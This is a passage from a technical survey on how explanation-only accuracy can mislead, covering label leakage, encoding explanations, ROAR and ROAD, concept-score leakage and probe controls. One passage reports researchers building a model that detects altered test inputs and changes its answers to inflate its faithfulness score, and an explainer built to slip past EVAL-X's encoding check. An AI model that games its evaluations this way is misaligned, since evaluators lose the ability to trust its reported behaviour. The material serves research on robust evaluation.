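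Penalizing the number of selected features makes label leakage worse. The selector can encode a digit's class by which single pixel it selects, even when showing real evidence for the digit may take dozens of pixels. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under such a penalty selects at most one feature per input. If the class is uncertain, the selector can encode different probabilities with different selections.

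In an experiment with handwritten digits, L2X could give its predictor only one pixel per image, but the predictor still identified 96.0 per cent of the digits correctly. A network given the whole image identified 97.8 per cent.

Joint training can also hide features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, heart imaging may be the best guide to the outcome, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector could show only the better image and leave out troponin, because the predictor can infer whether troponin is abnormal from the type of image it receives.

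Jethani and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which one feature always determined which of the others affected the class. Three jointly trained methods selected that feature in only 24 to 62 per cent of cases. In theory they should never select it, and the researchers attribute the exceptions to incomplete training and to limits loose enough to allow an extra feature.

Training the parts separately, as FRESH does, prevents them from developing a shared code. But an evaluator trained on finished explanations can still learn any code the explanations contain.

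### An evaluator that cannot learn the code

Jethani and colleagues' solution, EVAL-X, is an evaluator trained on inputs with randomly chosen features removed, never on explanations. Each feature has a 50 per cent chance of staying, regardless of the input. The pattern of missing features is therefore unrelated to the class, so the evaluator can learn only from the values that remain. With enough data and a flexible enough network, its output approaches the true probability of each class given any subset of features. The experimenter then gives it the explanations and measures its accuracy. Given only a full stop, it should assign about equal probability to both verdicts.

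They also built an explainer, REAL-X, whose selector trains with a predictor of this kind. The control, BASE-X, uses the same optimisation procedure but trains the selector and predictor together. The table shows the results for handwritten digits.

| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
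| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The most common digit makes up 11.4 per cent of the standard test images, so EVAL-X did no better than a constant guess on the pixels L2X selected. The other jointly trained methods also lost a lot of accuracy, while REAL-X lost only seven points.

The researchers also asked two radiologists to rank the four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others averaged between 2.29 and 3.57. The study was small, but it suggests that EVAL-X gives higher scores to explanations that contain evidence doctors can use.

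The 11.4 per cent may understate how informative the pixels are. EVAL-X normally trains on images that show about half of their 784 pixels, so its training would almost never include an image showing just one, and its predictions for such images are extrapolations. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X performed similarly to separate models trained on each subset of features, but 784 pixels have too many subsets for anyone to repeat that comparison on all of them.

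### Codes made of real evidence

EVAL-X can detect a code only if the selected values would not suggest the class by themselves. An explainer can therefore avoid detection by selecting values that do. Hsia and colleagues built such an explainer for a film-review classifier that was 92.5 per cent accurate. They counted how often each word appears in positive and in negative training reviews. Given a review and the classifier's prediction, their explainer outputs the words in the review that are most typical of the predicted class. It uses no other information about the classifier.

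| Words in the explanation | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

Hsia and colleagues treat a drop of more than ten points below the classifier's own accuracy as a sign of encoding. By that rule, EVAL-X detects encoding in the explanations with one or five words but not in the longer ones.

An explainer with access to EVAL-X can score even higher by trying the words of the review one at a time and outputting one for which EVAL-X predicts the desired class. A single word is then enough to match the classifier's accuracy. For an explainer without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of EVAL-X on the same data and used their combined vote instead. EVAL-X was 84.0 per cent accurate on the one-word explanations this produced, 80.0 per cent on those with ten words and 91.0 per cent on those with a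 hundred. The ten-word explanations would have failed the ten-point rule.

The words in these explanations are arguably real evidence. "Superb", unlike a full stop, suggests a positive review, so it helps to justify a positive label. Hsia and colleagues themselves note that EVAL-X is more about justifying the label than explaining the model. But for the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", their explainer would output "superb" if the verdict were positive and "drags" if it were negative. Either word would support the verdict without showing what the model relied on or that the review is mixed.

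### Showing the evidence for one class

Widely used attribution methods can hide opposing evidence too. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call a method class-dependent if its scores for the same input change with the class it explains. SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients are all class-dependent. Such methods can give low scores to features that make the chosen class less likely, and keeping only the highest-scoring features then removes this evidence.

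One example is a hospital discharge summary containing the phrase "pt denies chest pain", where "pt" means patient. Based on the whole summary, the patient might have a 55 per cent chance of returning to hospital. Without the word "denies", the chance might appear to be 80 per cent.

The same thing can happen with wolves and huskies. Suppose the two are equally common and each photograph offers two clues:

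- There is snow behind 80 per cent of wolves and 20 per cent of huskies.
- The tail is curled in 25 per cent of wolves and 75 per cent of huskies.

Suppose also that the clues are independent within each class. For a photograph with snow and a curled tail, the probability of a wolf is

(0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.20 / 0.35 = 57%.

A model that weighs both clues correctly therefore predicts "wolf" by a small margin. If the explainer can show only one clue to support this prediction, it shows the snow. Since 80 per cent of animals on snow are wolves, the explanation makes "wolf" look much more likely than the whole photograph does.

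The effect on accuracy over many photographs depends on which class the explainer explains. Even with both clues, no classifier can be more than 80 per cent accurate. If the explainer explains the predicted class, it always shows the background, which is the stronger clue and always agrees with the prediction. An evaluator that sees only the background is then 80 per cent accurate against the true class Y and 100 per cent accurate against the predicted class Ŷ.

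If the explainer explains the true class, it shows the background when this supports the true class and the tail when it doesn't. An evaluator that predicts the class its clue points to is then wrong only if both clues point to the wrong class, which happens in 0.2 × 0.25 = 5 per cent of cases. Its accuracy is 95 per cent, although it gets only one clue and a classifier given both can't exceed 80 per cent. The extra accuracy comes from the true label, which the explainer used to choose the clue.

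Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath prove general versions of these results, using the log-probability of the true label instead of accuracy. Explanations of the true class can predict the label better than the whole input does, and they report this with popular methods on clinical data. An explainer that uses only the input can't do this on average, but it can still make the predicted class look too likely for particular inputs, as in the snow example.

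They recommend "distribution-aware" methods, which select features to keep the class probabilities close to those for the whole input. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For the hospital note, this criterion favors keeping "denies".

A distribution-aware method can still overstate. If it could show only one clue for the photograph with snow and a curled tail, it would select the snow, because the 80 per cent that the snow alone suggests is closer to the whole photograph's 57 per cent than the 25 per cent that the tail alone suggests. It would show both if it had room for two, so the overstatement here comes from the limit on the explanation's length.

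### A definition of encoding

The examples so far have a common feature, which Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn into a definition based on conditional dependence. Let v be a set of features, x_v their values, and E_v a variable that is 1 if the explainer selects exactly that set and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for some set v, the label still depends on E_v once x_v is known. For a selection that the explainer actually makes, this means

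P(Y | x_v, E_v = 1) ≠ P(Y | x_v).

The right-hand side is the probability of the class given the displayed values. The left-hand side is the probability given both those values and the fact that the explainer chose to display them. In the full-stop example, the right-hand side is about 50 per cent, and the left-hand side is 100 per cent if the model's verdicts are correct. In the troponin example, the two sides differ because the choice between heart imaging and X-ray reveals a blood result that the explanation leaves out.

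The definition also separates two faults in the wolf example. When the explainer explains the true class, it shows snow only for wolves, because it would show the tail for a husky on snow. The probability of a wolf is 80 per cent given snow, but 100 per cent given that the explainer chose to show snow, so the explanation is encoding. When the explainer explains the predicted class, it always shows the background. The explanation is then not encoding, because the choice adds no information about the class, but it still makes "wolf" look more likely than it is when the tail is curled.

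According to Puli and colleagues, non-encoding explanations are transparent and simple to use because they contain all the informative inputs that the explainer used to produce them. The researchers prove that EVAL-X, FRESH and ROAR (which removes the highlighted features and retrains the model) do not reliably score non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. Their new score, STRIPE-X, ranks the two correctly.

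The definition also suggests measuring encoding with two predictors. One receives only the displayed values, as in EVAL-X, and the other also receives the information that the explainer selected them. If the second predictor has a lower log-loss, the selection adds class information. For snow in the true-class example, the correct probability of "wolf" rises from 0.8 to 1, which lowers the loss by log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits. With real images or texts, an experimenter may see each selection only once, so the second predictor has to generalise from similar selections and may miss a complicated code.

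Puli and colleagues also used STRIPE-X to test a large language model that explained the sentiment of film reviews. Although they had prompted it to give non-encoding explanations, its explanations were encoding.

### Remove and retrain

For attribution maps on images, the choice of features takes the form of a mask. One popular test of such maps is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019:

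1. Rank the pixels of every image by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranking pixels, say the top 30 per cent, with a fixed colour, such as the average colour of the dataset.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on altered test images, and repeat with other percentages.

If accuracy falls sharply, the map must have marked pixels that matter for the class. Earlier tests gave the altered images to the original model. Hooker and colleagues objected that this model had never seen images with missing pixels, so its accuracy might fall just because the images were unfamiliar. Retraining solves this problem, but it also lets the new classifier learn from the shape of the removed regions.

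Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this effect. Let C be the class label, M the mask and x′ the image after the experimenter has filled in the removed pixels. Splitting the information that x′ and M jointly carry about C in two ways, as in the proof of the data-processing inequality, gives their decomposition:

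I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′).

The left-hand side determines how accurate the retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the experimenter wants to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The last term, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is the class information in the mask that is missing from the altered image. If the mask is plainly visible in the image, the mitigator is zero and all the class information in the mask counts towards the result.

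They illustrate this with a task in which the class is the side of the picture that an object is on, both sides are equally likely, and the background is plain. A perfect attribution map marks the object, which ROAR then removes. If this leaves a black hole, the new classifier can tell the side from the hole's position. The decomposition gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, so accuracy stays at 100 per cent and ROAR wrongly rates the map as useless. If the experimenter fills the hole invisibly, the decomposition gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, so accuracy falls to chance and the map correctly gets the top score.

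Leakage has the opposite effect when the experimenter measures explanation-only accuracy on a masked image, keeping the highlighted pixels and removing the rest. The classifier can still use the shape of the mask, but high accuracy now counts in favour of the map, so leakage can raise the map's score.

### Masks without pixel values

Rong and colleagues measured the leak by training a neural network on masks alone, where each pixel was one or zero. They used CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, and eight attribution methods based on integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. With masks from one method, which averages integrated gradients over noisy copies of the image, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full images. By Fano's inequality, 80 per cent accuracy requires at least 1.97 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify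 the class.

They also trained a small network to identify which pixels of an altered image had been filled in. When the fill was a fixed colour, the network made almost no mistakes, so the mitigator must be close to zero. Both conditions for a large leak were therefore present.

The mask result alone doesn't show whether the explainer added the class information. A mask that follows the outline of a horse reveals the class because horses have a distinctive shape, which is already in the photograph. Another mask might reveal the class because the explainer highlights different areas for different predictions. One could separate these causes by explaining a randomly chosen class for each image and training the network on the new masks. If the network could still recover the true class, the outline would be a likely reason.

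For ROAR, however, the cause of the leakage does not matter. Even when the explanation outlines a horse accurately, the retrained classifier can recognise the horse from that outline after the experimenter has removed all its pixels.

### Filling the holes less visibly

Rong and colleagues could not remove the class information from the masks, so they tried to hide the masks. Their method, noisy linear imputation, replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all their values together. It then adds a little random noise so that a classifier can't recognise filled-in pixels by their exact relationship to their neighbours. In the test with the small network, these pixels were much harder to identify than pixels filled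 with a fixed colour.

Noisy linear imputation also made the results more consistent. Experimenters can remove the most important pixels first, which should make accuracy fall quickly, or the least important first, which should keep it high for longer. A good attribution method should do well in both tests. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour and the classifier was retrained, the average rank correlation between the two tests was −0.01, so the ranking in one did not predict the ranking in the other. The method whose masks leaked most was best in one test and worst in the other, as one would expect if leakage helps a method when the highlighted pixels are kept and hurts it when they are removed. With noisy linear imputation, the correlation rose to 0.61.

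The new filling method also made retraining less important. Rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 in the two removal orders, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for a fixed colour. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and named the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR on the same computer.

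Agreement between tests doesn't show that either is correct, since both could share a bias. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) object in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one being explained, and that ROAD still gives the model inputs unlike those it normally receives. Better filling reduces this second problem but doesn't eliminate it.

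A model's developer can also manipulate a test that involves no retraining. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish complete film reviews from those reduced to the highlighted words and those with the highlighted words removed. They then built a model that behaved normally on complete reviews but, on altered ones, gave whatever answer would raise its score. For attention-based explanations, the comprehensiveness score rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although predictions and explanations for the complete reviews stayed the same. Alterations should be harder to detect in images filled in by ROAD's method, but Hsia and colleagues tested only text with words deleted.

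Researchers still use both tests. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, introduced a version of integrated gradients that adds an image's broad structure before its fine detail. They included ROAD as a check on leakage and tested three networks trained on ImageNet photographs. Their method scored best on all three (0.267, 0.301 and 0.310), ahead of a method that starts from a blurred image.

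The paper describes its ROAD test as using "a fixed imputer". If this means the imputer filled the holes with a fixed colour, the test lacked the part of ROAD that hides the mask. It would still be less exposed to leakage than ROAR, because the model never trains on the masks and so can't learn to infer the class from them.

Kim and colleagues also ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, replacing pixels with average values. After they removed half of the pixels according to their own method, a retrained classifier was only about 30 per cent accurate, the lowest accuracy among the methods they compared. Leakage would raise accuracy in this test, so it can't explain the low result. It could explain part of their method's lead if the competing methods' masks leaked more.

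### Concept scores

Concept scores can also leak class information, even though the developer decides in advance what each score means. In a concept bottleneck model, one network scores a photograph of a bird on each named concept, such as "black wings", and a second network, the label predictor, predicts the species from these scores. The label predictor is thus an evaluator that receives only the explanation, so the model's accuracy is, by design, an explanation-only accuracy.

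The scores are graded, and in 2021 Mahinpei and colleagues showed that a label predictor can use graded scores to obtain information about other concepts or the class itself. Suppose two equally common species both have black wings, so knowing that a bird has black wings doesn't help tell them apart. If the developer trains both networks together, the concept predictor might learn to output 0.90 for one species and 0.97 for the other. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, so concept accuracy is perfect, but the label predictor can use the difference to separate the species every time.

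*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two forms of this problem. Let A be the correct annotation for a concept and S the model's representation of it, here a single score. Task leakage occurs if I(S;Y) > I(A;Y). In the example, S carries 1 bit about the species and A carries none. Inter-concept leakage occurs if S carries more information than A about another concept, such as beak colour.

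Developers can reduce task leakage by training the label predictor on the correct annotations instead of the model's concept scores. The annotations are all zeros and ones, so the label predictor can't learn to distinguish 0.90 from 0.97. Rounding the scores would also remove the class information encoded in such small differences. The first network could still encode class information by predicting some concepts incorrectly, but this would lower its concept accuracy.

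Most researchers in this field want to eliminate leakage, partly because it can interfere with interventions, in which a user corrects a concept score and the label predictor runs again. If the score also contains hidden information about the species, the correction may overwrite that information and make the prediction worse.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If an animal classifier's list leaves out "scales", the model can't reliably recognise reptiles from the listed concepts. It can be accurate only if other information about the photograph reaches the label predictor.

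He calls leakage benign if the hidden information covers what the named concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in an identifiable part of the representation, so that correcting a concept changes only that part. To encourage this, he adds a penalty for wrong class predictions when every concept has its correct value.

His main evidence comes from a task of identifying bird species with only 22 named concepts. A model whose label predictor was trained on the annotations was 47.6 per cent accurate, while a leaky model with 500 additional unnamed values and the new penalty was 73.3 per cent accurate. The two recognised the concepts almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937. Corrections also improved the leaky model's predictions, but they hardly helped some leaky models without the penalty, so leakage can do the damage its critics describe but doesn't always do so.

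Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the inputs with the largest weights in the two label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the top five inputs for each species were the same. Two versions of the non-leaky model with different random seeds shared 4.5, while a leaky model without the penalty shared 2.0 with the non-leaky one. He concludes that the leaky model with the penalty uses the concepts in much the same way as a model that researchers consider interpretable.

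This comparison ignores every weight outside the top five. Five hundred unnamed values can have a large combined effect even if each has a small weight, and the leaky model's 26-point advantage suggests that they do. Equal accuracy in recognising concepts doesn't show how the models classify species either, because a model can identify black wings correctly and still predict the species from other information.

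Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. The second claim is doubtful. If the label predictor receives only the displayed concept scores, those scores are enough to reproduce its answer, even if they are too few to identify the bird correctly. To reproduce the leaky model's answer, a user would also need the 500 unnamed values.

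## Discriminative power added by the trained evaluator

Even if the explainer adds no class information of its own, high explanation-only accuracy may come more from the evaluator than from the explanations. The evaluator classifies a new case by applying a rule g, learned from the training cases, to the explanation E. If the training cases are independent of the new one, the data-processing inequality gives I(g(E);Y) ≤ I(E;Y), where Y is the class, so the evaluator can't create information about the class. But it can compute the class from details that no reader would connect with it.

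### Two features that reveal nothing separately

Suppose each explanation of a wolf or husky photograph marks two patches, one in the top half and one in the bottom half. Each patch is on the left (0) or the right (1) with equal probability, and we call the positions a and b. The animal is a wolf if the patches are on different sides and a husky if they are on the same side, a relationship called XOR ("exclusive or").

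As with the lamp and its two switches, each position on its own is independent of the class. Logistic regression minimises its log-loss here by giving every case a probability of one half, so its accuracy is 50 per cent. (A straight line could separate one of the four combinations from the other three and classify 75 per cent correctly, but its log-loss would be higher.)

A neural network with two hidden units can compute

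(a + b) − 2 max(0, a + b − 1),

which is 1 when the patches are on different sides and 0 when they are on the same side. Its accuracy is 100 per cent.

The explanations carry 1 bit of class information in both cases, and the network created none of it. For logistic regression, the usable information is zero. A person would see two patches in unremarkable places and would learn nothing about the class unless they compared many examples and discovered the rule.

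*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a real case of this kind. The study took the internal representations of neural networks that model atoms and used linear regression to subtract whatever chemical composition could predict. It then trained evaluators to recover average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from the remainder. Ridge regression, a linear method, explained none of the variation in mass, while boosted decision trees explained 68 to 95 per cent. The subtraction had removed only the linear traces of composition, and the trees recovered the mass from the nonlinear traces that remained.

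The study calls the trees' result inflated and recommends linear evaluators for such tests. But the trees correctly showed that information about composition had survived. Their score would mislead only if taken as evidence that the information was easy to find.

### Solving the original task again

If much of the input survives in the explanation, the evaluator can simply learn the original task. Many attribution methods multiply each pixel's value by a gradient. For a linear model with weights w_j, the resulting map is

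E_j = w_j x_j.

An evaluator that weights each map entry w_j x_j by a_j / w_j computes Σ a_j x_j. It can therefore reproduce any linear classifier of the original image, as long as no w_j is zero. Even if the model's weights are random, the evaluator can do as well as a linear classifier trained on the raw pixels.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found something similar when they multiplied a fixed image by random numbers instead of the gradient. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially for handwritten digits, where the background is zero. They also randomised the layers of a large image classifier one block at a time, starting at the output. The shape of a bird was still visible in the integrated-gradients maps after they randomised several blocks.

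Privacy research provides further evidence. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations. In one, Zhao and colleagues reconstructed images better from a prediction and an attribution map than from the prediction alone. In another, Toma and Kikuchi recovered the private input to a linear regression without error from its exact Shapley values. In a linear model with independent features, each Shapley value is the feature's value minus its average, multiplied by its coefficient, so anyone who knows the averages and coefficients can reverse the calculation.

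An explanation can even reveal a feature that the input doesn't contain. Duddu and Boutet inferred attributes such as race and sex from the explanations of models that had never received those attributes, because other features were correlated with them. If attackers can recover this information from an explanation, an evaluator can probably recover the class too, regardless of how the explained model used the input.

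### Length, format and other surface clues

The evaluator can also use properties that have little to do with an explanation's content. Suppose an explainer selects sentences from a review until their combined importance reaches a threshold. If negative reviews typically need more sentences, the explanation's length is a clue to the class. The number of highlighted regions or the punctuation of a template could also be a clue. Unequal class frequencies help the evaluator too, but a baseline that always guesses the most common class accounts for that.

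Surface clues have misled researchers in a related field, who try to determine whether a language model saw certain texts during training. Some train a classifier on the model's internal activations. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites work by Das and colleagues in which classifiers with no access to the model did very well on several standard benchmarks, because the seen and unseen texts came from different periods and so differed in topic and style. Braun therefore requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences.

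For explanations, the control is an evaluator trained only on length, format and similar properties. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a comparable control, which replaces a language model's internal states with statistics about short character sequences in the model's input text.

Random labels can also test for a specific clue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains classifiers to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a classifier could do well by recognising the position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves only each position's success rate to learn. An experimenter who suspects that length gives away the class could shuffle the class labels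 among explanations of equal length. Any accuracy above the best constant guess would then come from length.

### Near-duplicates in the training and test sets

The data-processing argument relies on the training cases being independent of the new case. Keeping all explanations of one input in the same set does not ensure this, because a wildlife camera may take ten almost identical photographs of the same wolf within a minute, and these separate inputs could be split between the training and test sets.

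Random labels can detect this problem too, but only if all photographs of the same wolf get the same label. An evaluator that recognises individual wolves will then do well on the test set. If each photograph gets its own random label, the same evaluator can only match chance, because the label it remembers for a wolf is unrelated to the label on the new photograph. A better solution is to keep all photographs of an animal in the same set, and then use random labels to check for duplicates that the experimenter missed.

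### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have long debated the same problem. They train a classifier, called a probe, to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a network's internal states. If the probe succeeds, either the network represents parts of speech or the probe has learned to work them out.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. The network can't have learned these tags in its own training, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

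The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags but could memorise far more, so Hewitt and Liang conclude that its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6) than on the first, but the probe's selectivity was higher there (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising words.

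One objection to selectivity is that accuracy on random tags depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy fell substantially when the network's weights were random, because some representations make words harder to recognise. Selectivity therefore reflects both the probe's capacity and how easily words can be recognised from the network's representations.

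The control also requires the same words to appear in the training and test sets. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), some tasks used different word sequences in the two sets, so the control probe had nothing useful to memorise. Its scores were negative, which made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. Explanations have the same problem because most attribution maps are unique. A strong evaluator may therefore score at chance on random labels because no case it memorised recurs in the test set.

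### Counting the effort as well as the errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure instead how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. In one version, Ann has the labels and Ben doesn't. She sends him a small first batch using a code that treats all classes as equally likely. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and Ann uses its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total length is

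L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels of the next batch),

where t₁ is the size of the first batch, K is the number of classes, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i batches gives to the correct labels of the next. A probe that needs a lot of data makes poor predictions early on, which lengthens the code.

On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe was 97.5 per cent accurate on the real tags and 91.9 per cent accurate on the random ones. The code lengths differed much more, at 96,000 bits for the real tags and 515,000 for the random ones. On the layer below, which represents words without their context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 against 93.7 per cent), but their code was still longer (302,000 bits against 173,000). Across ten probes of different sizes and designs, the code was always shorter for the real tags, but accuracy was higher on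 them in only two cases.

They also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word layer. Randomising the weights lowered the first layer's accuracy on another part-of-speech dataset only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but it lengthened the code by half, from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. If explanations produced a long code but high final accuracy, this would suggest that the evaluator needed many examples to learn how the explanations relate to the class.

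### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as estimating mutual information, so the probe with the lowest log-loss gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They therefore reject the idea that a good probe should be weak. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that contains the information.

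They also object that selectivity penalises memory. The ideal solution to a control task is a table of words and their tags, and remembering words is part of knowing a language.

An alternative control removes some information from the representation and measures how much the probe loses. In English, for example, the part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. Given BERT representations, which reflect a word's context, an estimated 0.23 bits of uncertainty remain. Given fastText representations, which are the same for a word in every sentence, 0.39 bits remain, so the estimated gain from context is 0.16 bits. But the estimated gain was negative in six of the eleven languages studied. The true gain cannot be negative, so those results must come from imperfect probes.

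Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge a further consequence of their approach. If BERT gives different sentences different representations, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from its representation, so the representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would thus reveal something about language but nothing about BERT. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information. They do not define ease of extraction, but usable information is one way to define it.

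### What the debate means for explanations

Researchers have not settled on one kind of probe. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the way to judge a probe's accuracy. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) accepts that nonlinear probes can find information that linear ones miss, and asks which kinds are principled. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats the choice of design as unresolved and says its own method does not depend on that choice. In Braun's summary, a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control.

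Selectivity can also be high when measured information is low. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), linear probes predicted which of four answers was correct from the internal states of models that process images and text. The probes' selectivity was above 25 points for all five trained models, but the lower bound on information, calculated from log-loss, was at most 0.15 nats (0.22 bits) and was zero for several models. The probes often favoured the right answer but gave poor probabilities.

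The appropriate evaluator depends on the claim being made about the explanations. Someone who wants to show that explanations do not reveal a person's ethnicity should follow Pimentel and colleagues and use the strongest evaluator available. If the claim is that explanations make the class easy to see, a simple evaluator's success is better evidence.

Low capacity makes some forms of hidden computation impossible, but it doesn't make the evaluator a model of a human reader. A linear evaluator can combine differences too faint for people to see, yet it can't easily recognise the outline of a horse anywhere in a picture, as a person can.

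### A table of controls

The following results are invented. They describe an image task with ten equally common classes. The target is the true label, and every evaluator has the same design.

| What the evaluator learns from | Accuracy (invented) | What a comparison with the trained network's 82% indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best constant guess) | 10% | The explanations carry class information |
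| Explanations with randomly reassigned labels, one per group of similar cases | 10% | Recognising these groups doesn't explain the score |
| Explanations of an untrained network | 61% | Training the explained model made the class easier for this evaluator to recover |
| Explanations of the trained network | 82% | |
| Raw inputs | 85% | This evaluator does almost as well with explanations as with inputs |

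The untrained network has learned nothing about the classes, so the 61 per cent must come from input content and from the way the explainer works. Comparing the trained network only with chance would hide this. But the 21-point difference between the two networks does not measure how much of the trained network's score comes from its reasoning. Its maps might contain less of the image than the untrained network's maps and more of its prediction, in which case most of the 82 per cent could come from the prediction.

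The difference also can't be converted into bits. If 61 and 82 per cent were the best achievable accuracies, Feder and Merhav's limits would put the class information between 1.12 and 2.54 bits for the untrained network and between 2.07 and 2.96 bits for the trained one. These ranges overlap, so the untrained network's explanations could carry more information than the trained network's. Reporting log-loss as well would give a lower bound on the class information for each row, but subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a bound on the difference in information.

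Another useful baseline is the explained model's prediction. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a successful attack using explanations does not show that the explanations caused the privacy loss. They define the marginal leakage as

Δ = M(with prediction and explanation) − M(with prediction only),

where M measures the attacker's success and everything else stays the same, including the attacker's background knowledge and the number of queries. They give the example of an attack by Liu and colleagues that identifies which records were in a model's training data. It reached an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931 with seven explanation methods, but a version without explanations was also much better than earlier attacks. Part of the improvement therefore came from the new procedure.

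Suppose the explained model in the invented experiment is 84 per cent accurate. Its prediction alone would then identify the true label more often than the evaluator does from the explanations. To test whether the explanations add anything to the prediction, we could train one evaluator on the prediction alone and another on both, then compare their accuracy.

### Randomising the explained model

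Adebayo and colleagues used untrained networks for a different test, measuring how similar the explanation maps from a trained network and a randomised one were for the same images. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, so they can't help anyone find errors in what the network has learned. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed a good deal. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly permuted labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

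If a method's maps don't change when the network is randomised, an evaluator will score the same on both sets. But equal scores don't show that the maps are unchanged, because maps can change and remain equally easy to classify. For integrated gradients, the correlation between the original and randomised attributions fell to zero soon after randomisation began, because many attributions changed sign. Their absolute values still followed the outlines in the image, and an evaluator could use those.

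Plain gradients can produce an even more misleading result. In a linear network with weights w_k for class k, the gradient of that class's score is w_k for every image. If the explainer uses the gradient for the predicted class, the evaluator receives a different fixed pattern for each class and recovers Ŷ perfectly, even if all the weights are random. Plain gradients still pass Adebayo and colleagues' test, since new weights produce new maps. If the explainer instead provides gradients for every class in a fixed order, all images get the same set of maps and the evaluator can do no better than a constant guess.

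The control should therefore explain the same classes as the main experiment and keep the same target. If the target is the trained network's prediction, replacing it with the untrained network's prediction would change the task. All of the untrained network's weights should also be random. Hewitt and Liang's "untrained" baseline kept ELMo's trained word representations, and a linear probe on it was 96.3 per cent accurate, less than a percentage point below the trained first layer.

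A single random network might give unusually informative maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing the real result with those from many randomised networks. If B is the number of such networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + B).

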